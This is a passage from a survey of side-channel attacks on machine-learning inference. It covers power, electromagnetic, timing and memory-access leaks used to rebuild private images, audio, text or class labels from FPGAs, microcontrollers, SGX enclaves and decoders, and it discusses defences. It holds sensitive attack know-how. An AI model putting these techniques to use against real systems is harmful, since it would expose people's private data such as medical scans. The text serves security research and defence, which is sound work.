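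Wei and colleagues built templates from 300 digits and attacked 200 others. The classifier recognised 89.8% of the recovered images with 3-by-3 kernels and 79% with 5-by-5 kernels. When they averaged all the candidates instead of making overlapping patches agree, recognition fell to 15% and 10%. The average pixel error was small either way (2.98 with averaging and 1.65 with the agreement step, on a scale of 0 to 255), but averaging ruined the edges of the strokes. A reconstruction can therefore have a low pixel error and still be useless, particularly when most of the image is black.

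Wei and colleagues tried one mammogram. The background attack preserved the outline of the breast, and the template attack, which used a template built from handwritten digits, also recovered the gradual change in brightness from the edge towards the centre. This suggests that a template built from one kind of image can work on another, but they judged this single result by eye. They expected colour photographs and unfamiliar kinds of image to need much more profiling. The method depends on how the accelerator feeds pixels to the kernel, so it does not work directly on CPUs or GPUs.

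### Working backwards from known weights

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, used an attack that requires the weights but no table of profiled images. They measured the electromagnetic field near an unprotected microcontroller, a small processor common in household devices. The field comes from the same switching currents as the power consumption, and a probe held close to the chip can pick it up without any change to the circuit.

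Batina and colleagues first stole a network's weights by feeding it known inputs and comparing many traces. An attacker who already has the weights can reverse the method to look for the input. A user's input normally passes through the network only once, so the attacker gets a single trace and cannot average over repeated runs. But in the first layer of a fully connected network, the chip multiplies each input number by a different weight for every neuron. Batina and colleagues cut the trace into pieces, one for each multiplication, and treated the pieces involving the same input number as separate measurements of it.

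For example, suppose the secret x is a four-bit number, the known weights are 1, 3 and 5, and the attacker can read the exact Hamming weight of each product.

- The product 1·x has a Hamming weight of 2, so x is 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 or 12.
- The product 3·x has a Hamming weight of 4, which leaves 5, 9 and 10.
- The product 5·x has a Hamming weight of 4, which leaves only 9.

Real readings are noisy, so the attacker scores each candidate v instead of eliminating candidates. With known weights w₁, …, w_M, the attacker calculates the Hamming weights of v·w₁, …, v·w_M and picks the candidate whose Hamming weights correlate most strongly with the M measured signals. In Batina and colleagues' experiment, this needed 20 or more multiplications to work reliably, and most first layers have more neurons than that.

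The inputs were 32-bit fractional numbers. Batina and colleagues recovered the two leading bytes, which give the sign, the magnitude and roughly the first two significant digits. The 2018 paper shows that the correct bytes of an input stand out from the wrong candidates, but it gives no success rate over a collection of images. The same researchers presented the single-trace attack on its own a year later, in *Poster* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019).

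*SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the physical attacks on neural networks and the assumptions behind each one. All of them assume that the attacker can get close to the device, that the device has no defences, and that the attacker has an identical device to practise on. The attacks on inputs differ in how much else the attacker must know. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021), which recovers inputs from small embedded devices by simple power and timing analysis, requires the attacker to know the weights, as does Batina and colleagues' attack.

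| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker knows about the network | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, background detection | Unprotected FPGA | Image size and architecture | A silhouette |
| Wei and colleagues, power templates | Unprotected FPGA | Image size and architecture, plus traces for known images | Shades of grey |
| Batina and colleagues | Unprotected microcontroller | Input size, architecture and weights | Approximate input values |
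| *Leaky Nets* | Unprotected embedded device | Input size, architecture and weights | Input values |
| Horváth and colleagues | Unprotected FPGA | Nothing, but has labelled traces | The class of the image |

Horváth and colleagues think that needing exact weights makes input recovery less practical. An attacker who has to steal the weights first will get some of them slightly wrong, and the errors carry over into the recovered input. This matters less for the many networks whose weights are public.

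The attack in the table's last row is their own attempt to work without this knowledge. They recorded electromagnetic traces while an FPGA classified MNIST digits, and trained a recovery model directly on the traces and their labels. It correctly identified 886 of 1,000 test digits (88.6%). Always guessing the most common digit in that test set would have scored 12.7%. The result is close to Wei and colleagues' recognition rate with templates, but the recovery model outputs only a label, not a picture, and would need new labelled traces for a new task.

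Horváth and colleagues noted in 2024 that this kind of research had concentrated on image classifiers and other fairly simple networks. Other researchers have since measured the electromagnetic signals of language models.

### Reading a processor's power meter from software

Most attackers, unlike a cloud provider's staff, cannot attach a probe to a server. *PLATYPUS* (Lipp, Kogler and colleagues, November 2020) showed that they didn't always need one. Since 2011, Intel processors have contained an energy meter, RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which helps a computer stay within its power and temperature limits. On Linux, any program could read it without administrator rights.

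The meter's fastest reading changed only every 50 microseconds, about 125,000 times less often than Wei and colleagues' oscilloscope took a sample. Lipp and colleagues made up for this by repeating the same operation many times and analysing the readings statistically. On newer processors, they could tell apart different instructions, even inside an SGX enclave, and different Hamming weights of the numbers in a multiplication. On an older processor that estimated its energy use instead of measuring it, they could not tell the numbers apart.

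They then extracted encryption keys from real SGX enclaves. A program without special rights recovered a key for AES, a standard encryption method, in 26 hours on a machine with little other activity, and in up to 277 hours under more realistic conditions. An attacker who controlled the operating system, and therefore could precisely control the enclave's execution, recovered an RSA private key within 100 minutes.

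These results are for keys, and images are harder to recover with this method. An enclave reuses the same key, so an attacker can average away the noise over a very large number of operations, but a patient's X-ray may go through the network only once. The low sampling rate of Intel's meter is also a problem. The computation that Wei and colleagues recorded lasted about 70 microseconds, long enough for only one or two readings. A large network runs for longer, but each reading is still the total energy used over more than 100,000 clock cycles.

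No published study appears to have recovered a neural network's input from SGX power readings. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the closest work, DeepTheft, which used Intel's power meter to recover networks' layers and their sizes. The lack of a published attack does not show that inputs are safe. Recovering a class label takes far less information than recovering an image, and a malicious host might be able to make a badly designed enclave process the same encrypted image repeatedly, then average the readings to reduce noise.

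Intel responded with a change to Linux that restricted the meter to administrators, which stops ordinary programs from reading it but not the host. SGX is meant to protect against a malicious host, so for SGX Intel altered the readings themselves. The first update, in 2020, replaced the measured energy with an estimate based on the processor's activity, much as older processors had done. The estimates could differ from the real values by up to 50%, which inconvenienced data centre operators. In 2021, Intel switched to adding random noise and changing how often the reported energy updates.

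Intel illustrates the effect with a program that uses 169 joules on one input and 171 joules on another. An observer can tell the two inputs apart with the unfiltered meter, but the filtered meter might show anything from 165 to 185 joules for either. Over a full second, the error in the filtered power readings typically had a standard deviation below 2%, so the meter remained useful for its original purpose.

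Random noise mostly forces the attacker to take more measurements. If the noise in Intel's example were spread evenly over the 20 joules, independent between readings and added to the true value, its standard deviation would be about 5.8 joules. Averaging 100 readings would cut that to 0.58 joules, small enough for the attacker to detect a difference of 2 joules. Intel's filter is more complicated, and Intel says only that it "largely" reduces the correlation. In 2024, Intel extended the filter to another energy register on its server processors and revised the noise there. TDX machines also use the filtered readings.

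The filter protects only the readings that software can access. It does nothing against a probe on the power supply, and differences in power can also cause differences in running time.

### A power attack on the encryption step

With homomorphic encryption, the server handles only ciphertexts, but someone must first encrypt the data. The RevEAL attack (2022) recovers the message from a power trace of that step. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) calls it the first single-trace attack on homomorphic encryption.

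The target was SEAL, Microsoft's open-source library, and its implementation of an encryption scheme called BFV. To encrypt a message m, the user's computer picks a random u and two sets of small random errors, e₁ and e₂, and calculates

c₀ = p₀·u + e₁ + Δ·m and c₁ = p₁·u + e₂.

The public key is p₀ and p₁, and Δ is a large public constant. Everything except Δ is a polynomial, stored as a long list of numbers. Everyone can see c₀ and c₁, but the errors make it infeasible to solve for u. An attacker who learns e₂ can usually get u by subtracting e₂ from c₁ and dividing by p₁. Subtracting p₀·u from c₀ then leaves e₁ + Δ·m, and because e₁ is small compared with Δ, rounding gives the message m.

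RevEAL targets the code that generates the errors. This code took different branches for positive and negative numbers, so the shape of the trace showed each error's sign, just as ReLU's branch showed the sign of a neuron's sum. Smaller variations in power then narrowed down each error's size. On an unprotected RISC-V processor running SEAL 3.2, the attack reduced the work of recovering the message from an infeasible 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁴·⁴, or about 21. It applies to versions of SEAL before 3.6.

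Encryption happens on the user's machine, so the attack does not help a curious server. In the hospital example, an attacker would have to measure the hospital's computer. The danger is greater for cameras, medical sensors and other small devices that encrypt their own data where strangers can reach them.

### Masking, shuffling and noise

Masking protects a computation by mixing its data with random numbers. Wei and colleagues suggest adding a random r to each pixel x before the convolution, and subtracting its effect afterwards. For a layer with weights W,

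W(x + r) − Wr = Wx.

With a weight of 3, a pixel x of 100 and a random number r of 57, the chip calculates 3·157 − 3·57 = 300 = 3·100 without ever multiplying the pixel itself. Whole-number arithmetic on a processor wraps round at a fixed limit. If r is equally likely to be any number below that limit, so is x + r, whatever the pixel was, and measuring x + r alone reveals nothing about the image.

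ReLU complicates masking because it is not linear. If a neuron's sum is 5 and the mask is −9, then ReLU(5 − 9) − ReLU(−9) is 0, whereas ReLU(5) is 5. Each nonlinear function therefore needs its own masked version. An attacker can also measure the chip when it handles x + r and when it handles r, then combine the two readings. Stronger protection therefore splits the data into more random parts. Batina and colleagues note that masking has formal security proofs, but they expect it to slow a network substantially if every neuron needs fresh random numbers.

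The chip can also shuffle the multiplications within a layer, performing them in a new random order each time, because they do not depend on one another. Batina and colleagues' attacker then no longer knows which piece of the trace belongs to which weight. Wei and colleagues proposed a similar random order for the kernels, which would disrupt the nine-number signatures behind their templates. It would do much less against their background attack, which needs the trace of only one kernel. The shuffling code can also leak the order, which would let an attacker undo the shuffling. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) presents a shuffling algorithm meant to resist side-channel attacks and tests it on a neural network against correlation attacks.

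Wei and colleagues consider noise a weak defence because an attacker who knows its distribution can partly cancel it out. Noise should still work better against input recovery than against key theft, since an attacker with one trace has less to average. But Batina and colleagues' method finds repeated measurements inside a single trace, so a designer cannot assume that a single use is safe. Horváth and colleagues also mention hardware remedies, such as metal shielding and circuits that draw more even power, but a customer renting a server cannot add these.

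### Colour images from a shared chip in 2026

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, October 2026) describes an attack that takes detailed on-chip measurements without physical access to the hardware. The attacker and the victim are two customers sharing one unprotected FPGA, and the attacker's half contains a sensor made of ordinary logic gates. When the victim's circuit draws more current, the voltage across the whole chip dips slightly, which slows signals through the gates, and the sensor measures the delay.

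Earlier attacks with such sensors had recovered small greyscale images. Etim and colleagues produced 224-by-224-pixel colour reconstructions of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. When the accelerator processed red, green and blue at the same time, the trace contained only enough information for a grey image, so the attacker used a separate model to invent the colour. Adding this colour changed the average SSIM, a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical images, by 0.000.

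When the accelerator processed the three colours one after another, the attacker could recover each separately, so the colour came from the trace. The average SSIM was still only about 0.43. Shrinking the originals to the attacker's resolution and enlarging them again would alone have limited the score to 0.78. All these figures come from five photographs, with no prior-only baseline. They also depend on power tracking brightness, an assumption that Etim and colleagues call optimistic.

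Their other method starts from Hamming weights, which they regard as physically more realistic. They replaced each colour value in the ImageNet training photographs with its Hamming weight and trained classifiers on the resulting images. In a software test with 50,000 photographs and perfect Hamming weights, the best classifier was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the same design on ordinary photographs and 0.1% for random guessing. A classifier can still work without most of the bits in each pixel because the shapes in the picture remain.

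The real traces gave much weaker results. Etim and colleagues tried nine photographs, and the best classifier recognised four. The classifier that had scored 74.2% in software recognised two. No classifier recognised any of the three low-contrast photographs.

The experimental conditions also favored the attacker. The victim's circuit contained a single filter of the network's first layer and ran at 25 megahertz, while cloud accelerators typically run at 100 to 300. Etim and colleagues amplified the victim's signal and had the victim process each photograph more than once, because the sensor could record only half of the photograph at a time. Collecting the data took about 33 minutes per photograph, mostly because the connection to the computer was slow. Amazon gives each of its cloud FPGAs to one customer at a time, so the attack does not yet apply there.

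Etim and colleagues tested a defence that swaps each pixel value for a nearby one with a different Hamming weight. It reduced the victim's accuracy more than the attacker's. At the mildest setting, the accuracy of the victim's VGG-19 network fell from 72.4% to 28.5% in software tests, while that of an attacker using the same network design fell only from 63.6% to 60.6%. The defence changed the brightness of most pixels by nearly the maximum allowed but their Hamming weight by only one. At the strongest setting, attackers regained some accuracy by retraining their classifiers on altered images. The attacker could learn the swaps because they were the same for every image, so Etim and colleagues recommend a random or image-dependent rule.

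## 2019 to 2022: running time gives away inputs and predictions

Measuring power takes a probe, a sensor or access to a meter, but anyone who can tell when a computation starts and ends can measure its running time. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers used running time to recover the outlines of images and the classes that networks assigned to them. They ran these experiments outside TEEs, but a TEE does not hide running time, so the same leaks matter for enclaves.

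### Three causes of varying running time

The simplest cause is a branch. Max-pooling goes through a patch of numbers, storing the largest so far and replacing it whenever it finds a larger one. It stores a new maximum four times for the patch 1, 3, 5, 9 but only once for 9, 5, 3, 1, so it finishes the second patch slightly sooner, although the answer is 9 in both cases.

Arithmetic can also take longer for some numbers than for others. Suppose a multiplication takes 10 clock cycles, but only 4 if one of the numbers is zero. With one multiplication per pixel, a row of 28 pixels takes 20·4 + 8·10 = 160 cycles if 20 of them are black, which is stored as zero, and 124 cycles if 26 are black. Extremely small numbers often slow arithmetic down. In the common 64-bit format, nonzero numbers smaller in magnitude than about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ are "subnormal" and need a special representation, which many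 processors handle more slowly.

Finally, a processor lowers its clock speed when it uses too much power, and its power use depends on the data it is processing. A program that needs 4.4 billion cycles takes 1 second at 4.4 gigahertz and about 1.023 seconds at 4.3 gigahertz.

### Image outlines from multiplication times

*Floating-Point Multiplication Timing Attack on Deep Neural Network* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used differences in multiplication time to recover input images from a small network on a microcontroller. Horváth and colleagues classify the result as a silhouette, like those Wei and colleagues obtained from power traces. The attacker needed to know the image size, but not the network's architecture or weights.

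An outline is roughly what one would expect from multiplication times, which can separate zeros from other numbers, and so background from foreground, but reveal much less about shades of grey. The attacker also needs separate times for different parts of the image, because the total time would show only roughly how many pixels are black. Someone close to the device can get these separate times from a physical trace, but a remote user normally cannot.

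### Recovering numbers from floating-point exceptions

Besides slowing a processor down, a product too small for the normal format can make it raise an exception, which interrupts the program and notifies the operating system. In *Faulty Point Unit*, Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2022) showed that a host could use these exceptions to recover numbers multiplied inside an SGX enclave. The attack relies on exceptions instead of running time, so it works more like the page-fault attacks of 2015.

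Programs usually ignore such exceptions, and a processor setting controls whether they interrupt execution. Alder and colleagues examined seven software kits for building enclaves and found that five did not fully reset the processor's floating-point settings when the enclave started running. A program on the host, even without administrator rights, could therefore switch the exceptions on, call the enclave and check whether one occurred.

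Suppose the enclave multiplies a secret s, between 0 and 1, by a number x that the attacker chooses. An exception occurs if s·x is below about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. As in Spielman and colleagues' attack, the attacker searches for the tipping point, which here is the value of x where the exceptions start. If that point is 8.8 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, then s is 2.2 / 8.8 = 0.25. In a test with 1,000 random secrets, the search took 1,040 calls per secret, and the average error was less than one millionth.

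Alder and colleagues then attacked two tiny neural networks. They recovered the sizes of all four first-layer weights in one network and eight of the 16 in the other. They could not recover signs or biases, and the method may fail if the enclave rescales its inputs first. The attack recovers the company's weights rather than a customer's data because the attacker has to choose one of the two numbers in each multiplication. Intel, Microsoft and Fortanix have since changed their kits to reset the settings every time a program enters the enclave.

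### PyTorch's running time reveals the class

Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, found the max-pooling branch in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Grover and colleagues had removed the same weakness from the older Torch library in 2018.

The target model was a small image classifier with two max-pooling layers, running on ordinary Intel processors. Shukla and colleagues timed each layer and checked which pairs of CIFAR-10's ten classes they could tell apart. Timing one max-pooling layer distinguished all 45 pairs, and timing the other distinguished 44. When they switched to average pooling, which has no branch for updating a maximum, timing the pooling layers distinguished fewer than half. Max pooling probably reveals the class because images of one class produce similar patterns in the earlier layers, and therefore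 similar numbers of updates to the maximum.

The recovery model was another small neural network. Its input was a list of 100 numbers, each the median of 500 timings of one image, so each prediction used 50,000 runs of the target model. All 100 images came from the same class, which the recovery model identified correctly 99.35% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

This test probably overstates how well the attack works. Shukla and colleagues collected 1,000 lists for each class, but CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images per class, so the lists must have shared many images. The recovery model may have partly learned to recognise particular images by their timing.

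In *Whispering MLaaS*, an extended version of the study, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence that the class itself affects running time. They timed 2,000 different images from each of ten classes and found that the average times differed, although some classes overlapped closely. They then ranked the classes by total running time, using four partly overlapping batches of images, and the rankings were consistent in 80% of cases.

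The same version tests a more realistic attacker, an ordinary user of the victim's server. This attacker watches the list of running programs and times the victim's program from start to finish. The victim ran 1,000 inferences on a single class while other programs competed for the same processor core. The recovery model identified the class correctly 91% of the time with four programs running and 83% with eight.

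The attack works only if every input in the victim's batch belongs to the same class. Shukla and colleagues give the example of a Covid clinic that submits all its patients' data once a day, but such a batch would normally contain both positive and negative cases, and the total time would reflect both.

Their repair stores the old maximum and the new number next to each other in memory, then reads back the larger one. The program does the same number of assignments for every patch, and the recovery model's accuracy fell to 12%. The code is still not quite data-oblivious, because the address it reads depends on which number is larger. The conditional moves that Grover and colleagues used avoid this problem.

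Some leakage probably remained after the repair. Timing still distinguished 7 of the 45 pairs of classes at one max-pooling layer and 14 at the other, although the statistical test should almost never separate two classes with identical timing. Shukla and colleagues nevertheless treat anything below half as equivalent to guessing. They acknowledge that an attacker could still exploit other operations with more effort.

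They say the repair adds 1 to 2 milliseconds per inference and call this slight. But their small network took less than a millisecond per image without the repair, so if the figure applies to that network, the repair more than doubled its running time. Meta accepted the report as a valid issue in February 2022 but did not pay a reward.

### Why a single query is hard to read

Suppose that two equally common classes differ by 5 microseconds in average running time, and that the noise in one measurement has a standard deviation of 50 microseconds. Averaging n independent runs divides that standard deviation by √n. The attacker then picks the class whose average running time is closer to the measured average.

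| Runs averaged | Remaining noise | Chance of picking the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 microseconds | 52% |
| 100 | 5 microseconds | 69% |
| 2,500 | 1 microsecond | 99.4% |

With a single run, which may be all that a patient's X-ray provides, the attacker does hardly better than a coin toss.

Timing the same image repeatedly removes the machine's noise, but not the differences in running time between images of the same class. An unusual photograph of a horse might take as long as a typical photograph of a ship, however often the attacker measures it. Shukla and colleagues reduced both kinds of variation by using 100 images and 500 repetitions.

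Shukla and colleagues suggest that an attacker might be able to make the victim's computer send the same input again by interfering with the server's replies. A service can at least stop a malicious host from replaying an encrypted image by making the enclave reject messages it has already processed.

### Hertzbleed turns power into time

Cryptographers have long protected secret keys with constant-time code, which is data-oblivious and also avoids instructions whose clock cycle count depends on the numbers they process. In 2022, *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues) showed that constant-time code can still leak, because each cycle takes longer when the processor slows its clock.

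In each run of one experiment, every core of an Intel desktop processor repeatedly shifted the bits of the same 64-bit number. The operations were the same in every run, and only the number changed. The clock alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz, and it spent more time at the lower speed when the number had 48 ones than when it had 32 or 16.

An attacker can therefore exploit differences in power without a power meter, and Intel's restrictions on its meter do not help. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this over a network on two implementations of SIKE, an encryption method, from Cloudflare and Microsoft. They sent specially designed messages that made the computation get stuck on zeros if their guess about one bit of the key was right. Thousands of operations on zeros used less power, so the clock ran faster and the reply came sooner. They recovered the full keys in 36 and 89 hours. (Other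 researchers have since broken SIKE in ways that need no side channel.)

Wang and colleagues did not attack a neural network. Reading a user's input this way would be difficult because the clock speed responds to the total power used over millions of cycles, so it cannot reveal one input pixel or one ReLU. A network as small as the one in the PyTorch study could also finish before the clock speed changed. But the effect has been used outside cryptography. *Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers' website, describes follow-up work in 2023 in which one web page used it to read pixels from another in Google's Chrome browser.

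According to the same website, Intel and AMD did not plan to fix the problem in their processors' internal software. Turning off the feature that raises the clock above its base speed usually stops the leak but makes the processor significantly slower.

### Zeros in Intel's matrix unit

Newer timing attacks target hardware built for AI. Intel's recent server processors contain Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that AMX works faster on zeros. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average when the blocks contained no zeros, 45,953 when half the numbers were zeros and 38,747 when all of them were. The difference remained when they fixed the processor's clock speed, so the clock-speed changes behind Hertzbleed do not explain it. They suspect that the unit skips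 some of the work for zeros.

They used this to find out which weights were zero in a single-layer network with 64 weights. The attacker sends an input with a random pattern of zeros, then one with the opposite pattern, and compares the times. A non-zero input number slows the run only when the matching weight is also non-zero, so many such comparisons reveal which weights are zero. The attack identified 60% of the weights correctly after 5 minutes and all 64 after 50 minutes.

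THOR recovers only whether each weight is zero, not the inputs. But the zeros that ReLU passes to the next layer depend on the input, so even a ReLU without a branch can change the speed of the next multiplication. *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) had already described a timing attack on the predictions of small embedded networks that take advantage of zeros.

*FeatureBleed*, published in February 2026 by some of the researchers behind THOR, uses this effect to recover part of the input. In one test, the recovery model had to identify which of ten surgical procedures a patient in a Texas hospital had undergone. It was right 61% of the time on AMX and 70% on Nvidia's A100 chip. In a test on medical images with 11 classes, it was right only 25% of the time. Wider networks leaked more.

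The right baseline for the surgical procedures would be the same recovery model without the response time. Random guessing would score 10%, but comparing against that exaggerates what the timing contributes, because the recovery model also received the network's answer and the patient's non-sensitive details. These can help identify the procedure on their own. For example, knowing that a patient is male rules out a Caesarean section.

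The attacker sends the queries here and can repeat them, so the limit of one query does not apply. Repeating them helps because the typical gap of 20,000 to 30,000 cycles is only about 10 microseconds on a 3-gigahertz processor, and internet delays usually vary by more than that.

### Constant-time code and fixed response times

Constant-time code removes the branches, but it can avoid slow arithmetic only if the processor has suitable instructions. ARM, whose processor designs most phones use, added a setting that makes some instructions take the same time whatever data they process. *Data Dependent Instruction Timing Channels*, a 2019 project summary, noted that the setting did not yet cover floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks rely on.

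Software cannot change how a matrix unit handles zeros. *FeatureBleed* estimates that removing the shortcut for zeros from AMX would increase the energy per operation by up to 25% and double the running time. Dizani and colleagues could measure a significant difference only after the unit had been idle, so they propose keeping it constantly active, which would use 2.59% to 12.33% more power.

A service can instead leave the computation unchanged and delay each reply until a fixed time has passed. If runs take between 7 and 9 milliseconds, the service sends every reply after 9 milliseconds, so the response time reveals nothing to a remote user. In the tests with the Texas records, this added 7.24% to the response time on average. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the leak, said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences.

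The fixed time has to cover the slowest run, so the method adds long delays to fast runs when running times vary widely. It is also harder to apply to a language model that streams its reply, because each token has its own timing. It offers little protection from the host, which may be able to see when the enclave stops computing and starts waiting. The enclave could fill the wait with dummy calculations, but these would have to look like the real ones and would use extra energy.

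## 2021 to 2024: generative models rebuild images from traces, and replications test them

A recovery model that only predicts a class can be as simple as the logistic regression that Grover and colleagues used. Rebuilding the image is harder because the model has to produce thousands of pixel values that fit together. In 2015, Xu and colleagues recovered a rough outline from page faults after studying libjpeg's source code by hand. Hähnel and colleagues later used finer measurements to recover reasonable colours as well, but they still had to try several versions of the colours and pick the best-looking one themselves.

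In 2021, researchers began using generative models to rebuild images from traces. These are neural networks that learn from a large collection of images to produce new ones of the same kind. The attacks became more automatic and the pictures more convincing, but the results also became harder to judge, because a generative model can produce a realistic face without any information about the victim's face.

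### Faces from an image decoder

In *Private Image Reconstruction from System Side Channels Using Generative Models*, Yuan, Wang and Zhang (2021) exploited leaks in libjpeg and uPNG, which decompress JPEG and PNG images, rather than in a neural network. They considered networks a poor target because operations such as matrix multiplication access the same memory addresses whatever the input is.

The leak still matters for secure inference because, if the hospital sends its X-ray as a JPEG file, the enclave has to decode the file before the network can use it. Grover and colleagues' tool Privado removes the risky branches from the network, but it wouldn't stop a decoder that runs before the network from leaking.

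Yuan and colleagues ran the decoders outside an enclave and recorded every memory access with Pin, an Intel tool that monitors running programs. They then discarded the details that an outside observer would not see. They tested three levels of detail separately: the 64-byte block of memory accessed (a cache line), the 4,096-byte page, and a single bit showing whether the program was reading or writing. These traces are cleaner than a real attacker's, which would contain noise and miss some accesses.

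One image produced at least 730,000 records in libjpeg and about 1.3 million in uPNG, most of them unrelated to the image's content. Earlier attackers had to find the useful records themselves, but Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network, the trace encoder, to do this. They folded each libjpeg trace into three grids of 512 by 512 numbers, which keeps records from the same part of the program close together, and filled the leftover cells with zeros. The encoder reduces the grids to a list of 128 numbers, called z, and a second network, the decoder, turns z into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels.

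During training, an extra encoder also produces a z from the real photograph. For a photograph i with trace T, training tries to minimise

L₁(i, î_image) + L₁(i, î_trace) + β · D(q(z|i) ‖ p(z|T)).

L₁ measures the difference between two pictures, pixel by pixel. The decoder draws î_image from the real photograph's z and î_trace from the trace's z, and the first two terms shrink as these pictures get closer to the photograph. Each encoder gives a probability distribution over possible values of z rather than a single z, q for the photograph and p for the trace. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much these distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. The small constant β sets how much this term counts. The photograph thus guides the training of the trace encoder. The attack itself uses only the trace encoder and the decoder, since the attacker has no photograph.

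The resulting pictures tend to be blurred because, when several faces fit a trace equally well, the safest guess for each pixel is a compromise between them. Yuan and colleagues therefore added a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator redraws the picture and a discriminator is trained to distinguish redrawn pictures from real photographs. The generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real, which it does by sharpening edges and adding detail, while a penalty keeps the redrawn picture close to the blurred one.

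They trained separate models on celebrity faces (CelebA), video frames of people performing six kinds of action, and bedrooms. To score a reconstruction, they mixed the real image with 99 others from the test set and checked whether a similarity measure ranked the real one first. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

| What the trace records | Faces | People in action | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
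| Cache line | 47.3% | 38.2% | 10.0% |
| Memory page | 16.2% | 35.9% | 2.3% |
| Read or write | 19.6% | 33.4% | 2.2% |

With 499 other images instead of 99, the score for faces rebuilt from cache lines was 28.7%, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Bedrooms were hard to match, probably because they contain many small details.

The read-or-write result surprised Yuan and colleagues, who described this side channel as seeming to carry very little information. But one bit per memory access adds up to more than 730,000 bits per image, compared with 393,216 in the uncompressed picture (128 × 128 pixels, three colours, eight bits per colour). Most of the trace's bits are the same for every image, but a small useful fraction is enough to tell many faces apart.

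The attack was weaker on uPNG, where it matched 18.8% of faces from cache lines. Different colours often produced the same uPNG trace, so the model could not recover them reliably. The attack also did much worse when the attacker could not assume what kind of picture to expect, matching only 4.4% of libjpeg images from a mixed collection of 100 classes.

### One encoder for images, audio and text

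Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Automated Side Channel Analysis of Media Software with Manifold Learning*, extended the idea to other kinds of data, in work they presented at a security conference in 2022. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then expands the list again. Their version compresses a trace and expands it into the private file. (CipherSteal, a later attack on networks inside TEEs, reuses these encoders and decoders.)

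The approach assumes that realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, while a few properties, such as the way a face is turned, its skin colour and its hair, describe it fairly well. The recovery model therefore searches for a plausible face that fits the trace instead of working out each byte separately. A list of 128 numbers was enough to describe a face, and using 256 made no visible difference.

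The same trace encoder design works with three decoders. The image decoder generates pixels. The audio decoder generates a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is over time, which software then turns into sound. The text decoder predicts one word at a time from the trace and the words it has already predicted.

For images and audio, the training loss has three parts:

50 · L_explicit + L_implicit + L_privacy.

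L_explicit measures the point-by-point difference between the result and the real file, but using it alone produces blurry results. L_implicit comes from a discriminator that checks whether the result looks or sounds real. This encourages sharper results, but a model can score well by producing the same few realistic faces for everyone. L_privacy therefore checks whether the result preserves the sensitive fact, such as whose face it is or which disease a chest X-ray shows.

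Yuan and colleagues attacked libjpeg, the audio and video program FFmpeg, and the spell checker Hunspell. They again recorded memory accesses with Pin, this time at the level of 4-byte cache banks, 64-byte cache lines and 4,096-byte pages.

| Program and data | Test | Score across the three side channels | Reported baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| libjpeg, celebrity faces | A face-recognition service accepts both pictures as the same person | 43.5% to 45.4% | 0.2% |
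| FFmpeg, spoken digits | A classifier hears the right digit | 21.6% to 24.2% | 10% (guessing) |
| FFmpeg, spoken digits | The voice is similar enough to the real speaker's | 23.2% to 29.1% | Guessing among 184 speakers |
| Hunspell, image captions | The predicted word is correct | 42.1% to 43.4% | 0.0000% |
| Hunspell, everyday dialogue | The predicted word is correct | 37.4% to 38.1% | 0.0183% |

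Page traces worked about as well as cache-bank traces for faces, although a page is 1,024 times larger than a cache bank. In the GAN study, page traces matched far fewer faces than cache-line traces did. Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the privacy term in the loss, which focuses the model on identity, but the two studies also used different tests.

The text results are mixed. The model reconstructed "I'm sorry to hear it" as "I'm sorry, say that", but it reconstructed the next question exactly. In other sentences, it kept the general subject but lost the grammar.

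They also tried a more realistic attack with no special access to the operating system. A spy program on the same processor core fills the cache with its own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the victim program used in the meantime. This technique, called Prime+Probe, still matched 34% to 38% of faces on Intel and AMD processors. It slowed libjpeg from 5 milliseconds to about 20 on the Intel machine.

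However, Prime+Probe traces varied so much in length that Yuan and colleagues had to run libjpeg eight times on the same image and join the traces. Running another program on the same core at the same time reduced the match rate for faces on Intel from 36.9% to between 27.6% and 30.7%.

### Finding the leaking code

A trained recovery model can also help developers find the leak. In the autoencoder study, Yuan and colleagues added attention to the trace encoder. Attention multiplies each part of the data by a learned weight, so parts with larger weights have more influence on the result. One set of weights picks out promising segments of the trace, and another picks out individual records within them.

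Each record comes from a memory access by a particular instruction, so a record with a large weight can be traced to the function containing that instruction. In libjpeg, tracing these records led to 41 functions, including the image-transformation code that Xu and colleagues had found by hand. In FFmpeg, a program of over a million lines whose side channels had received little study, it led to well over a hundred. A person still has to check the source code, but no longer has to search the whole program.

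The GAN study had used a different method for the same purpose. Yuan and colleagues calculated how strongly each record affected the reconstruction and found that 31 of the 754,139 records in a libjpeg trace affected it most.

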